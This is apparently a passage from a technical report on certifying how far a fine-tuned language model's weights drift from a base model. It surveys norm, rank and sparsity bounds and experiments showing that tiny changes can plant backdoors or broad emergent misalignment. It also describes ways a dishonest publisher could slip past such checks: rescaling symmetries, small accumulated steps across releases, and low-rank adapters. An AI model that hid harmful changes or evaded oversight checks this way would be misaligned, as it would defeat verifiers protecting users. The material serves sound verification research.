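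A verifier who applies the formula also needs s, which the provider can publish for each matrix, and a spectral bound on the drift. A Frobenius bound is a safe substitute, but it can be loose. For a 4,096 by 4,096 drift with entries of equal size and random signs, the verifier would overestimate ε by a factor of 32. Adding a rank bound to the policy limits the overestimate. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the Frobenius norm is at most the spectral norm times the square root of the rank. For a drift of rank 8, the overestimate is therefore at most a factor of 2.83.

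*FragileFlow* (2026), a paper on the robustness of foundation models, describes a layer-by-layer bound of this kind as "explicit but conservative". Its alternative uses the gradient, which measures how fast the score for one particular input changes as the weights change. The change in the score is at most the length of the gradient times the size of the drift, plus a curvature term proportional to the square of the drift. This bound can be much smaller than the layer-by-layer one, but the curvature term is hard to bound, and *FragileFlow* suggests ignoring it or controlling it separately. An auditor with access to the base model could compute these gradients only for inputs it thought to try. The robustness proofs of Zhong and colleagues also apply around one given input. Both methods can therefore miss a planted backdoor, because only the publisher knows which input triggers it.

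### Attention layers

A transformer processes text as tokens (short pieces of text), each represented by a vector. For every token, an attention layer computes a score against each token in the text, using a query matrix and a key matrix. The softmax function turns these scores into positive shares that sum to 1. The layer then transforms the token vectors with a value matrix and outputs their average, weighted by the shares. Because the scores are products of one token's vector with another's, the layer becomes more sensitive to changes in its inputs as those inputs grow.

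Suppose the tokens are the single numbers 0, B and −B, and all three matrices are equal to 1. The first token's scores are all zero, so each token gets an equal share and the first token's output is 0. If the first token rises from 0 to a small number t, its scores against the other two become tB and −tB, and its output rises by about (2B² + 1)t/3. The output therefore rises 67 times as fast as the token for B = 10, and 6,667 times as fast for B = 100. This ratio keeps growing with B, so no single constant limits the sensitivity for all inputs. Kim and colleagues proved this in 2021, according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026).

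Limiting the size of the inputs restores a constant. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this is a minor restriction in practice, because the input space is finite and therefore bounded. But in a weight certificate the publisher is an adversary, who may be able to enlarge the inputs. The policy therefore has to cover the word embedding table and the learned scale factors in the normalisation layers, because both affect the size of the vectors that reach attention. The GPT-2 certificate of Shang and colleagues seems to omit the normalisation layers.

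Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derive bounds on how strongly attention responds to changes in its weights. For a small change in the query matrix, the output changes by at most the size of that change times

‖W_V‖ ‖W_K‖ ‖X‖³ m / √d

Here W_V and W_K are the value and key matrices, X is the matrix of token vectors, d is the dimension of the query vectors, and all norms are spectral. m lies between 0 and ½ and depends on the shares. It is largest when a token divides its attention equally between two others, and close to zero when a token attends to only one other or equally to a great many. The bound for the key matrix has the same form, but the bound for the value matrix is proportional to ‖X‖ rather than to its cube. Doubling the inputs therefore multiplies the bound by eight for a change in the query or key matrix and by two for a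 change in the value matrix. A policy that allows the same ε for all three matrices permits very different worst cases. Since m depends on the text as well as the weights, a verifier who knows only that the drift is small has to assume the worst value, ½.

Much of the looseness can come from the method of analysis. Suppose a layer's weight matrices all have spectral norm 1 and a text has 1,000 tokens, each with a vector of length 1. An earlier formula that Yudin and colleagues quote contains the square of the number of tokens and gives an upper limit of about 2 billion on the layer's sensitivity to its input. They improve a result of Castin and colleagues to derive a formula that contains only the square root, which lowers the limit to 95.

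Even careful analysis of how weight changes affect a model's output can leave huge constants. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) bounds the ratio of the largest change in any output number to the largest change in any weight. The ratio is at most 3HA³BN³ for a layer with H attention heads (parallel copies of the mechanism), token vectors of N numbers between −A and A, and weights between −B and B. This bound does not depend on the length of the text, but it again contains the cube of the input size. For a layer of GPT-2's dimensions, with 12 heads and vectors of 768 numbers, and with A = B = 1, the bound is about 16 billion. A certificate that no weight had moved by more than a millionth would then guarantee only that no output number had changed by more than about 16,000.

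### Transformers trained under norm limits

Developers could make these bounds tighter by keeping norms small throughout training. Newhouse and colleagues did this with transformers of 145 million parameters, capping the norm of each weight matrix after every training step. They also removed the normalisation layers, rescaled the attention scores, and made each residual connection take a weighted average of a layer's input and output instead of their sum. They could then use the caps to compute a bound on how strongly the whole model responds to its input.

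| Cap on each matrix | Bound on input sensitivity | Validation accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% | 160 |
| none (standard model) | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The model with a cap of 16 matched the standard model's accuracy but needed four times as much training text. Its bound on how much a change in the input can change the output is 10^264, which is too large to rule out any behaviour. Newhouse and colleagues explain that the output's sensitivity to changes in the weights depends closely on its sensitivity to changes in the input, because a change in an early layer reaches the output through all the later ones.

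Newhouse and colleagues recorded the largest activation (a number passed between layers) in a batch of 393,000 tokens. It was 160, which suggests that the model operates far below its theoretical worst case. That is encouraging for an engineer who wants stable training, but a verifier who suspects a backdoor can't rely on it, because the batch contained ordinary text, which is unlikely to include the inputs that a backdoor affects.

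Small models can combine tight bounds with good performance. A transformer with 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, predicted 60% of the validation text correctly with a sensitivity bound below 2. Newhouse and colleagues also trained two image classifiers to about 45% accuracy, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with 7,618.8. The classifier with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy when they altered the images to fool it. For models of this size, a norm certificate might give a verifier a useful limit on behaviour.

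Xie and colleagues trained much larger models, with 1.7 billion and 8 billion parameters, while holding the spectral norm of every hidden matrix at a fixed value. The smaller model reached the final loss of a model trained with AdamW, a standard optimiser, in 19% fewer steps, and averaged 56.4% on a set of benchmarks, against 54.8% for the AdamW model. A publisher could therefore certify the spectral norm of each hidden matrix in a competitive model, but this would not lead to a useful bound on the whole model. In one of their tests, the best loss came with a norm of about 2 for a square matrix. The smaller model has 28 layers, and a plain chain of 28 such matrices, one for each layer, can lengthen a vector by a factor of about 268 million.

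### Equal functions with different norms

Conversely, two models with very different norms can behave identically, so one may satisfy a norm bound that the other violates. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states that, as a result, multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the network's function unchanged.

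For example, a unit with incoming weights 3 and 4 and a single outgoing weight of 2 contributes 7 × 2 = 14 to the next layer on the input (1, 1). With α = 10, the incoming weights become 30 and 40, the outgoing weight becomes 0.2, and the contribution is still 70 × 0.2 = 14. The drift has a norm of about 45, more than eight times the norm of the three original weights, but the two networks give the same output on every input.

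An honest publisher can run into this by accident. According to *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026), training can move a network towards configurations in which adjacent layers differ greatly in scale while its function stays the same. A drift certificate counts all of this movement, but the publisher can remove it before committing by rescaling each unit to bring its weights as close as possible to the base model's. Alternatively, a certificate could measure a quantity that rescaling doesn't change, such as the products of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, describes training algorithms based on these products.

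A dishonest publisher can use the same symmetry to satisfy an absolute bound. If the policy limits the norm of the first matrix to 0.5 but doesn't limit the second, the publisher can choose α = 0.1. The incoming weights in the example then have norm 0.5 instead of 5, the outgoing weight grows from 2 to 20, and the network's outputs stay the same. A policy that bounds both matrices prevents this, because the product of the two norms stays at 10.

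Even a bound on every matrix does little to constrain a classifier's answers, because dividing the last matrix by 1,000 divides all the scores by 1,000 and leaves their order unchanged. Newhouse and colleagues note more generally that anyone can reduce a classifier's sensitivity bound from K to 1 by dividing its scores by K. Rescaling the scores does affect a language model's text, because the model picks each word at random according to its scores, but whoever runs the model can undo this by adjusting the sampling temperature.

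Normalisation layers create a similar symmetry. RMSNorm, a common type, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned scale factor. The division turns both (3, 4) and (30, 40) into (0.85, 1.13), so multiplying the preceding matrix by ten has no effect, apart from that of a tiny constant added to prevent division by zero. The 1.7-billion-parameter model of Xie and colleagues normalises its query and key vectors this way, so the overall scale of its query and key matrices does not affect its output.

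When a matrix's output is normalised, a drift bound is meaningful only relative to the matrix's norm. If a query matrix has Frobenius norm 100, a drift of norm 1 changes it by 1%. If the provider had stored the same matrix divided by 100, which behaves identically after normalisation, a drift of norm 1 could erase it, and a slightly larger drift could replace it with a scaled-down copy of any other matrix. The policy should therefore set ε as a fraction of the base matrix's norm.

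An, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training*, tested how much the scale matters in practice. They trained 600-million-parameter language models with the norm of each matrix fixed at one, two or five times a reference value. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed between 15.28 and 15.33 in all these runs. The learned scale factors in the RMSNorm layers were smaller when the matrix norms were larger, which offset much of the difference. The models were trained separately rather than rescaled from one model, but a verifier could not have used their matrix norms to tell which predicted text better.

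A model whose weights are all zero passes every upper bound on norm, rank or number of nonzeros, and gives the same output for every input. An absolute weight certificate is therefore no evidence that a model can do anything, and a customer who wants such evidence also needs a behavioural certificate. A drift certificate with a bound of zero is more informative, because zero drift means the published model behaves exactly like the base model.

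### How much a permitted change can encode

Bounds on rank and sparsity limit how many different models a publisher can produce from a given base, whatever the architecture. A 768 by 768 matrix, the size of GPT-2's attention matrices, has 589,824 entries. A rank-8 adapter for it consists of two thin matrices, B and A, with 12,288 entries in total. Of these, 64 are redundant, because multiplying B by any invertible 8 by 8 matrix and A by its inverse leaves BA unchanged. The drift BA therefore has 12,224 free parameters, 2.1% as many as an unrestricted change to the matrix.

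To turn this into a limit on information, the policy must also fix the precision, since a single real number of unlimited precision could encode any file. If the adapter stays unmerged and its entries have 16 bits each, it can hold at most 196,608 bits, or about 25 KB. Adapters of this kind on all 48 attention matrices in GPT-2 together contain as many numbers as one full matrix.

A sparsity bound can be far stricter. Suppose a publisher may change 100 weights in a 4,096 by 4,096 block of 16-bit numbers. Specifying which of the 16.8 million weights changed takes about 1,875 bits, and specifying their new values takes 1,600 bits. The total is about 3,500 bits, equivalent to about 440 characters of plain text.

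A norm bound restricts information much less, and only through rounding. With a Frobenius bound of 0.05 on the same block and weights encoded at a scale of 2^24, the publisher could store nearly 10 bits per weight in the permitted drift, or 20 MB in all. At a scale of 4,096, most changes that small disappear in rounding, and the capacity falls to about 58 KB. For comparison, a rank-8 adapter for the block with 16-bit entries holds 131 KB.

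These limits matter if the policy is meant to stop a publisher from storing something in the model. Suppose a customer fears that its records, which are newer than the base model, will end up in the published weights. If the policy allows 3,500 bits of change, the publisher can make at most 2^3,500 models, which can give at most 2^3,500 different answers to a fixed prompt. A file of 10,000 random bits has 2^10,000 possible contents, so the chance that any permitted model would reproduce the customer's file is at most 2^−6,500. Real records are not random, so the limit applies to their size after the best possible compression.

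The same counting limits how far a publisher can tune a model to a known test. Suppose an auditor draws test questions at random from a large population after the provider has fixed the base model, and then publishes them. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that a given model scores much better on the test than on the population. Multiplying that bound by the number of permitted models bounds the chance that any of them does. With 3,500 bits of permitted change, about 490,000 questions are enough to ensure with 99% confidence that no permitted model's test score is off by more than five percentage points. For a rank-8 adapter on a single GPT-2 matrix, the auditor would need 27 million questions. An auditor who can keep the questions secret until the publisher has committed to its model needs only about 1,060, and no weight certificate. With either method, the guarantee covers only average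 performance, so it does not rule out a backdoor that responds to one question in a billion.

### Small changes with large effects

A change that carries little information can still alter a model's behaviour completely. If a two-class classifier's last matrix has one row per class, swapping the rows reverses every answer. The swap adds a vector to the first row and subtracts it from the second, so the drift has rank 1. One bit describes the change, since the publisher either swaps the rows or leaves them alone. A tight norm bound might exclude this drift, but any rank bound that allows a change at all also allows this one.

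The base model already contains most of what such a change needs. If it has a hidden unit that responds only to a rare phrase, changing the one weight that connects this unit to an output can make the phrase determine the answer. Specifying which weight to change in a block of 16.8 million, and its new value, takes about 40 bits. The counting argument rules out large amounts of new content, such as a stored file, but it doesn't rule out switching on, redirecting or suppressing an ability that the base model already has.

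Low-rank changes also accumulate over layers. A network without activation functions is equivalent to a single matrix, the product of its weight matrices. A rank-8 drift in one layer changes this product by a matrix of rank at most 8, and the changes from different layers can add up. The overall change can have rank 96 in a 12-layer network, and could have full rank in a 96-layer network of width 768, even though the drift in each layer is within the rank-8 policy.

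*The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2023) proves a much stronger result for both transformers and ordinary networks with activation functions. Under mild conditions on the ranks and the architecture, some set of low-rank adapters makes the adapted model exactly equal to a chosen target model. For ordinary networks, the paper also gives the rank that suffices to approximate the target within a small error. Adapters with 2% as many free parameters as the base model have too few to reproduce every model of that size, so an exact match requires either higher ranks or a target much simpler than the base model, though a harmful target may well be simple.

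The theorem establishes only that suitable adapters exist, and ordinary training might never find them. A verifier cannot rely on this, because the threat model lets the publisher construct its drift by any means, including editing the weights by hand. Using a rank bound to rule out a harmful behaviour would require a proof that no drift within the bound produces it, and the expressivity results suggest that such a drift may exist.

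Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions and for some kinds of network, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with access to the complete weights. A verifier who sees only a commitment and a valid weight certificate has less information, and so cannot detect such a backdoor either.

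## Experiments on how much behaviour can change within a bound

In theory, harmful changes can fit within almost any useful bound, but a weight certificate could still exclude most of them if they tend to be larger than ordinary changes. Shang and Chen argue in the April version of their paper that harmful changes do tend to be larger. They write that ordinary fine-tuning produces changes with a small norm relative to the base weights and a low effective rank, and that adapter methods change few weights. Planting a backdoor or removing safety training, they say, typically takes coordinated changes across several layers or large changes to particular parts of the weights. They conclude that an attacker must either stay within the bounds, which makes the attack much less effective, or exceed them and risk detection.

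Shang and Chen offer thin evidence for this. They cite one study for each kind of attack, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) on backdoors in instruction-tuned language models and Jain and colleagues (2024) on how safety training works, and none for ordinary fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues conclude that safety training changes a model's weights only minimally, which gives little reason to think that undoing it takes a large change. The detection trials in both versions of the paper don't test the argument, because they use drifts constructed to break the policy. Shang and Chen left real backdoors out of the materials they released, citing safety, and supplied synthetic drifts instead.

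The policy bounds each block separately, so a harmful update can pass even if it is coordinated across layers. It would fail on size only if its drift exceeded the norm limit, which Shang and Chen recommend setting at two to three times the drift of legitimate fine-tuning.

If harmful updates are usually this large when nobody tries to keep them small, certificates would catch careless publishers. But a publisher could deliberately stay within the bounds, and a single example of a small, harmful change is enough to show that the bounds do not rule out the harm.

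### Broad misalignment from low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples can make a language model misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it by training models on code with unmarked security flaws. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to open-ended questions unrelated to code.

Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that a single rank-1 adapter can produce the effect. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment on the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They froze the model, trained one rank-1 adapter on risky financial advice, and regularly sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. A second language model scored the answers. The share of coherent but misaligned answers rose steeply once training on the risky advice began, and the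 same happened with a rank-32 adapter. A rank-1 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix trains 8,192 numbers, 0.05% as many as the matrix contains. Even the tightest rank bound that permits any change would therefore admit this kind of drift.

The experiment is less informative about norm bounds. Rao and colleagues used a scaling factor of 256 for the rank-1 adapter, so its drift may be large in norm. A policy that limited both rank and norm might have excluded the adapter.

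Rao and colleagues also doubt how robust the effect is. At first, training on 40 examples of safe financial advice seemed to reverse the misalignment and protect the model against further harmful training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after matching the lengths, the researchers could misalign the model again. They saw no strong effect on StrongReject, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests. They also could not consistently reproduce the sudden shift in the adapter's weights that Turner and colleagues had linked to the change in behaviour. These findings cast doubt on how lasting and general the misalignment is, but they do not contradict the basic result that a rank-1 adapter can produce it.

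In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) tested whether a higher rank leads to more misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on the 6,000 insecure code samples from Betley and colleagues, using adapters of four ranks and full fine-tuning, which can change every weight.

| Change allowed | Misaligned, of all answers | Misaligned, of coherent prose answers |
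|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| Rank 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| Rank 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| Rank 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| All weights | 0.3% | at most 1.6% |

The tightest rank limit produced the most misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a model with few trainable parameters cannot learn to write insecure code as a separate skill, so training amplifies a misaligned persona that the model already contains. They suggest that with more trainable parameters, the model can learn the narrow skill without amplifying the persona.

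This pattern does not hold everywhere. On the 7-billion and 14-billion versions of the model, the same data made at most about 2% of answers misaligned at every rank. On the 32-billion version, full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of answers misaligned, compared with about 1% for good medical advice. A verifier who knew only the rank of the drift could not have predicted any of these outcomes.

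The training text matters more. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) wrote a harmful and a harmless answer to each of thousands of prompts, covering three subjects and four tasks, such as giving advice and summarising. Training adapters on the harmful answers for one subject and task caused misalignment on the others too, most strongly on prompts with the same task. Further adapter training on harmless answers, from almost any subject and task, brought the misalignment rate back to near zero. The harmful and the corrective training used the same kind of adapter, so a rank bound would allow both or neither.

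### Single facts, single weights and 13 parameters

An attacker may be able to change one answer without any training. Meng and colleagues showed in 2022 that they could rewrite a fact stored in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, by adding a rank-one matrix to one of its weight matrices. For example, the edited model might place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even when the question was reworded, while most of its other facts stayed the same. The edit can alter every entry of the weight matrix, so a tight sparsity bound would exclude it but a rank bound would not.

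Yu and colleagues reported in 2024 that setting one particular weight of Llama-7B to zero destroyed the model's ability to write text and reduced its accuracy on standard tests to the level of guessing. This drift has one nonzero entry and rank 1, the smallest count and rank that any change can have. The number of changed weights is therefore a poor guide to the effect on behaviour, although this particular change would be of little use to a dishonest publisher, because customers would notice at once that the model was broken.

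Very small updates can also produce useful abilities, particularly with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by adjusting only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes at 16 bits each. On harder tests, including competition mathematics, they achieved 90% of the usual improvement while training a thousandth of the usual number of parameters.

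Supervised training, in which a model imitates given answers, needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. That is still only 1,300 to 13,000 numbers, fewer than in a rank-2 adapter for a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* similarly reports that low-rank adapters matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, even at small ranks. The lab had expected this on information-theoretic grounds, because a reward that only marks an answer right or wrong carries at most one bit per attempt, which leaves little for the weights to store.

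None of the three standard bounds measures the number of trained parameters. Morris and colleagues used a form of low-rank adapter in which each trained number can affect a whole matrix. Their 13 numbers could therefore change millions of weights and violate a sparsity bound that 13 separate edits would satisfy. A publisher could use a general-purpose proof system to prove the stricter statement that 13 secret numbers and a public recipe generate the whole drift. This proof would limit the publisher to 2^208 possible models and leave almost no room for hidden data, but it would still allow a large change in what the model can do.

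These experiments rewarded correct answers, so they don't show that harmful behaviour can be trained with equally small weight changes. But the capacity argument doesn't depend on what is rewarded, and a dishonest publisher can reward any behaviour.

### Size and direction

Most small changes to a model's weights do not destroy its performance. When Yu and colleagues kept the critical weight and removed 7,000 other weights of the largest magnitude, Llama-7B's performance hardly dropped. This change is far larger than removing the critical weight alone, both in norm and in the number of weights changed.

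Drake and Eberstadt made a similar comparison for misalignment. They measured the average difference between a model's internal activity during misaligned answers and during aligned ones. They then added a vector in that direction to the activity of another model, which shared only its pretraining with the first. On average, 2.8% of the second model's answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random vectors of the same length. In one experiment, a sentiment vector of that length gave 0.4%. Adding a fixed vector to a layer's output amounts to changing one bias vector, so the harmful and harmless changes were the same size and kind and differed only in direction.

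The training runs show that the more harmful change can be the smaller one, at least when measured in the model's activity rather than its weights. The rank-1 adapter, which produced the most misalignment, shifted activity by 88 units on a fixed set of prompts. Full fine-tuning on the same data shifted it by 154 units and produced almost no misalignment. The rank-1 shift pointed partly along the misaligned direction (cosine 0.17), while the full fine-tuning shift pointed slightly against it (cosine −0.10).

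Small changes may usually be harmless, which matters for accidents, but a dishonest publisher can look for the harmful direction.

A publisher could use one linear proof to show that its drift has no component along a public vector. A policy could therefore restrict the direction of drift instead of its size, but the directions that Drake and Eberstadt found lie in the model's activity, and restricting them has unpredictable effects. When Drake and Eberstadt trained a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice while continually pushing its activity away from the misaligned direction, misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50%. Pushing along random directions gave 16% to 19%. They think that training compensated for the push by relying on the persona more heavily. With insecure code, however, training at right angles to the direction did reduce misalignment. A verifier would need to know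 which kind of data the publisher had used, which a weight certificate does not reveal.

### Norm limits against poisoned updates

The most direct tests of norm limits against attackers who know about them come from federated learning. Lycklama and colleagues trained one classifier on handwritten digits, with 30 of 3,383 clients taking part in each round, and another on small colour photographs, with 40 of 100 clients per round. The attackers tried to make the shared model misclassify certain images while staying accurate on the rest. Some targets were common, such as all 7s or all green cars, and others were rare, such as 7s written in the European style or aeroplanes in Southwest Airlines colours.

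Without a norm limit, an attacker who controlled one client in every round kept the model misclassifying more than 95% of the common targets among the digits and more than 80% among the photographs. Lycklama and colleagues then limited the norm of clients' updates, in most experiments to 1.5 times the median, and let the attackers adapt to the limit.

| Attack under a norm limit | Digits | Photographs |
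|---|---|---|
| One client in one round | fails | fails |
| One client in every round, common target | succeeds on under 10% of target images | succeeds on under 10% |
| One client in every round, rare target | reaches 50% after 75 rounds | reaches 50% after 500 rounds |
| Many clients in every round, common target | exceeds 50% with 26.7% of the selected clients | exceeds 50% with 50% of the selected clients |

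The difference between common and rare targets explains why earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether norm limits work. Many honest clients have ordinary 7s in their data, and their updates keep correcting the model, but few have European 7s, so a small malicious influence can build up uncorrected. Adding an artificial pattern to common images made them behave like rare ones, and raised the attacker's success rate by more than 85 percentage points for digits and 25 for photographs. Attackers could also implant rare targets by mislabelling their training images and otherwise following the protocol. The harmful update then comes from ordinary training and need not look unusual.

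The right limit also depended on the model. A limit of 1.0 stopped the common attack on digits with almost no loss of accuracy. A limit of 10 was too loose to stop the attack, and 0.1 slowed honest training. For the photographs, a limit of 5 worked, 30 was too loose, and 1 slowed honest training.

The successes in these experiments do not carry over well to weight certificates. A norm limit protects a federated model by preventing one client from outweighing the others, whose honest updates then dilute or reverse the attack. With a weight certificate, the publisher alone produces the entire drift in the weights, so there are no honest updates from others to counteract it.

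The attack on rare digits also needed little total movement. The limit on each update's norm never exceeded 0.86 in these runs. If the server averages 30 updates, one attacker can move the shared model by at most 0.029 per round, or 2.2 over 75 rounds, which is about four times the norm of a typical honest client's update in a single round. The attack succeeded even though the other 29 clients were sending updates that fitted the model to their own data. A publisher working alone might need less movement.

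The slow attack suggests that the verifier should require every certificate to refer to the same base model. If each certificate measured drift from the previous release instead, a publisher could accumulate a large change in small steps over a series of releases.

Zhu and colleagues tested norm checks against cruder attacks, with 10 malicious clients among 100. The attackers reversed the sign of their updates, enlarged them, added noise or mislabelled one category of data. On two sets of medical scans and a table of forest data, models trained with the checks were more accurate than models trained without them. RiseFL's approximate check gave almost the same accuracy as an exact norm check. These results concern overall accuracy. A customer can measure that without a certificate, and a backdoor can leave it unchanged.

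### Limits that reduced harm

Drake and Eberstadt also found that limiting the norm can remove a harmful skill. They repeated full fine-tuning on insecure code with a penalty proportional to the squared norm of the drift. As they strengthened the penalty, the rate of insecure code fell from 9.9% to zero, and the share of coherent answers rose from 59% to 99%. A strong enough norm limit can evidently keep a model from learning what harmful data teach. It might also keep the model from learning anything useful, but they did not repeat the test on harmless data. Misalignment on other subjects stayed near zero, between 1 and 9 answers in 800, but it was near zero without the penalty too, so the experiment cannot show whether a norm limit would prevent broad misalignment where it does occur.

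The best evidence that a rank bound is protective comes from the model trained on bad medical advice. Drake and Eberstadt took the drift from full fine-tuning and kept only its strongest components, up to a chosen rank. The fewer components they kept, the less often the model gave misaligned answers, and the rate approached that of the fully fine-tuned model only at high ranks. A rank bound would have excluded the full drift, and truncating the drift to satisfy the bound would have removed much of the harm.

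Truncating a finished drift to a given rank does not search for the most harmful drift of that rank. Rao and colleagues trained under the rank-1 limit from the start, and the adapter still misaligned the model. An attacker who knows the policy would train this way, so a truncation experiment overestimates how much harm the bound prevents.

Rank limits look more useful against accidental damage. Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that low-rank adapters tended to learn less about code and mathematics than full fine-tuning, but preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. In reinforcement learning, *Structure Over Scale* reports that raising an adapter's rank beyond a threshold caused a sudden and irreversible collapse in performance at moderate batch sizes (the number of examples used for each update). A customer might therefore take a rank-8 certificate as some evidence that the publisher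 did not accidentally damage the model, provided that the publisher trained it in the ordinary way, which the certificate cannot prove.

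## Would ordinary fine-tuned models pass?

A policy is useful only if honest publishers can satisfy it. Shang and Chen expect they can, because in their account ordinary fine-tuning produces drift with a small norm relative to the base weights and a low effective rank. Measurements of real models support the norm claim for some training methods but contradict the rank claim for every common method except adapters.

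### How far training moves the weights

*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) compares thirteen released models or training stages with the checkpoints they started from. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports two reinforcement learning runs. One trained all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, and the other trained adapters on a 32-billion-parameter model for 100 steps.

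| Training | Drift relative to the base weights | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Long further training on code or mathematics | about 100% | Altaf |
| Complete post-training of seven released chat models | 1–13% | Altaf |
| Supervised stage of OLMo 2 1B | 9.8% | Altaf |
| Preference and reinforcement learning stages of OLMo 2 1B | under 0.5% | Altaf |
| Reinforcement learning, all weights, 14B model | about 0.1% | *What Broke & Why* |
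| Reinforcement learning, adapters, 32B model | about 0.016% | *What Broke & Why* |

These models differ in size and length of training, but the gap between supervised training and reinforcement learning also appears when both start from the same model. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) fine-tuned two models once with each method. Supervised training moved the weights 2.4 times as far as reinforcement learning in one model and 6.9 times as far in the other.

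Whether such drifts pass depends on the limit. In the April version, Shang and Chen test, among other things, full fine-tuning under a norm bound of 0.05. If the weights of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix are typically 0.02 in size, the matrix has a norm of about 82, and 0.05 is 0.06% of that. Of the drifts in the table, only the one from adapters is clearly below this limit. The drift from the supervised stage of OLMo 2 would be about 160 times the limit.

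### Full rank with a few strong directions

Fully fine-tuned models fail any useful rank bound. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues trained a model further on code and measured how many directions account for 90% of the squared norm of the drift. Even at the earliest checkpoint, the number was 10 to 100 times a typical adapter rank, and it grew with more data. An exact rank test also counts the remaining directions, however weak, so a policy that limits the drift to rank 1,000 on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would still reject these models.

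A policy could instead use stable rank, which is a matrix's squared Frobenius norm divided by its squared spectral norm, so small singular values hardly affect it. Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions and compared the change in its weights with random matrices of the same shape.

| Measure, as a share of the maximum rank | Fine-tuning | Random matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values above 1% of the largest | 97.3% | 99.6% |
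| Entropy effective rank | 81.6% | 92.8% |
| Stable rank | 9.7% | 43.6% |

The measures give different results because the drift has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. Shang and Chen's claim is wrong for this model by the usual definition of effective rank (the second row), but closer to the truth by stable rank.

A publisher could prove that the stable rank of the drift Δ is at most s by committing to a vector v of length 1 and showing that the squared Frobenius norm of Δ is at most s times the squared length of Δv. Honest full fine-tuning could pass this test, and random noise would fail. But a verifier would learn little about what the publisher trained on. Altaf's runs on instructions, Wikipedia articles and Python code had stable ranks of 9.7%, 9.3% and 9.4%. Training on text with shuffled words gave the lowest stable rank, 4.2%, so it would pass most easily. Altaf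 also trained on pairs of better and worse answers, then repeated the run after swapping the labels in a random half of the pairs. The second model learned no preferences, yet the two drifts had almost the same size and stable rank.

### Why reinforcement learning seems to change few weights

A sparsity bound looks more promising for reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that 68.5–96% of the weights stayed the same in ten released models, compared with 6–15% after supervised training. In the four models whose rank they measured, the drift still had 99.2–99.8% of the maximum rank. Drift can have high rank even when few weights change. For example, changing every diagonal entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and nothing else affects 0.02% of the entries but produces drift of rank 4,096.

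Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text close to what the model would already write. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, attribute it to the number format. When they repeated their training with 32-bit numbers instead of BF16, the models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) similarly found that only 0.54% of the 32-bit weights stayed the same after an update in one reinforcement learning run.

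*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) attributes the sparsity of weight updates to BF16 rounding. About 99% of weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step, but BF16 cannot register a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight. A weight of 0.01 has to move by about 0.00004, while a typical step at the learning rates used in reinforcement learning moves it by 0.000003. Training software usually accumulates these small steps in a 32-bit copy, so some stored weights eventually change, in this example after about 13 steps in the same direction.

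Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Path Not Taken* that rounding is only part of the explanation. In five models trained from the same checkpoint with different data and algorithms, the sets of changed weights overlapped more than expected by chance (0.58 against 0.43 for one matrix, where 1 means identical sets). When they scrambled a layer's structure without changing what the network computed, the overlap in that layer fell to chance. They conclude that the base model influences where updates concentrate, and that BF16 rounding hides the small changes elsewhere.

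The structure of the base model helps to explain which weights visibly change, but how many change depends on the number format and the learning rate. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues themselves found that the sparsity largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate. Sparsity also occurs outside reinforcement learning. In Altaf's first supervised runs, which kept the weights in BF16 throughout, 77–98% of them never changed.

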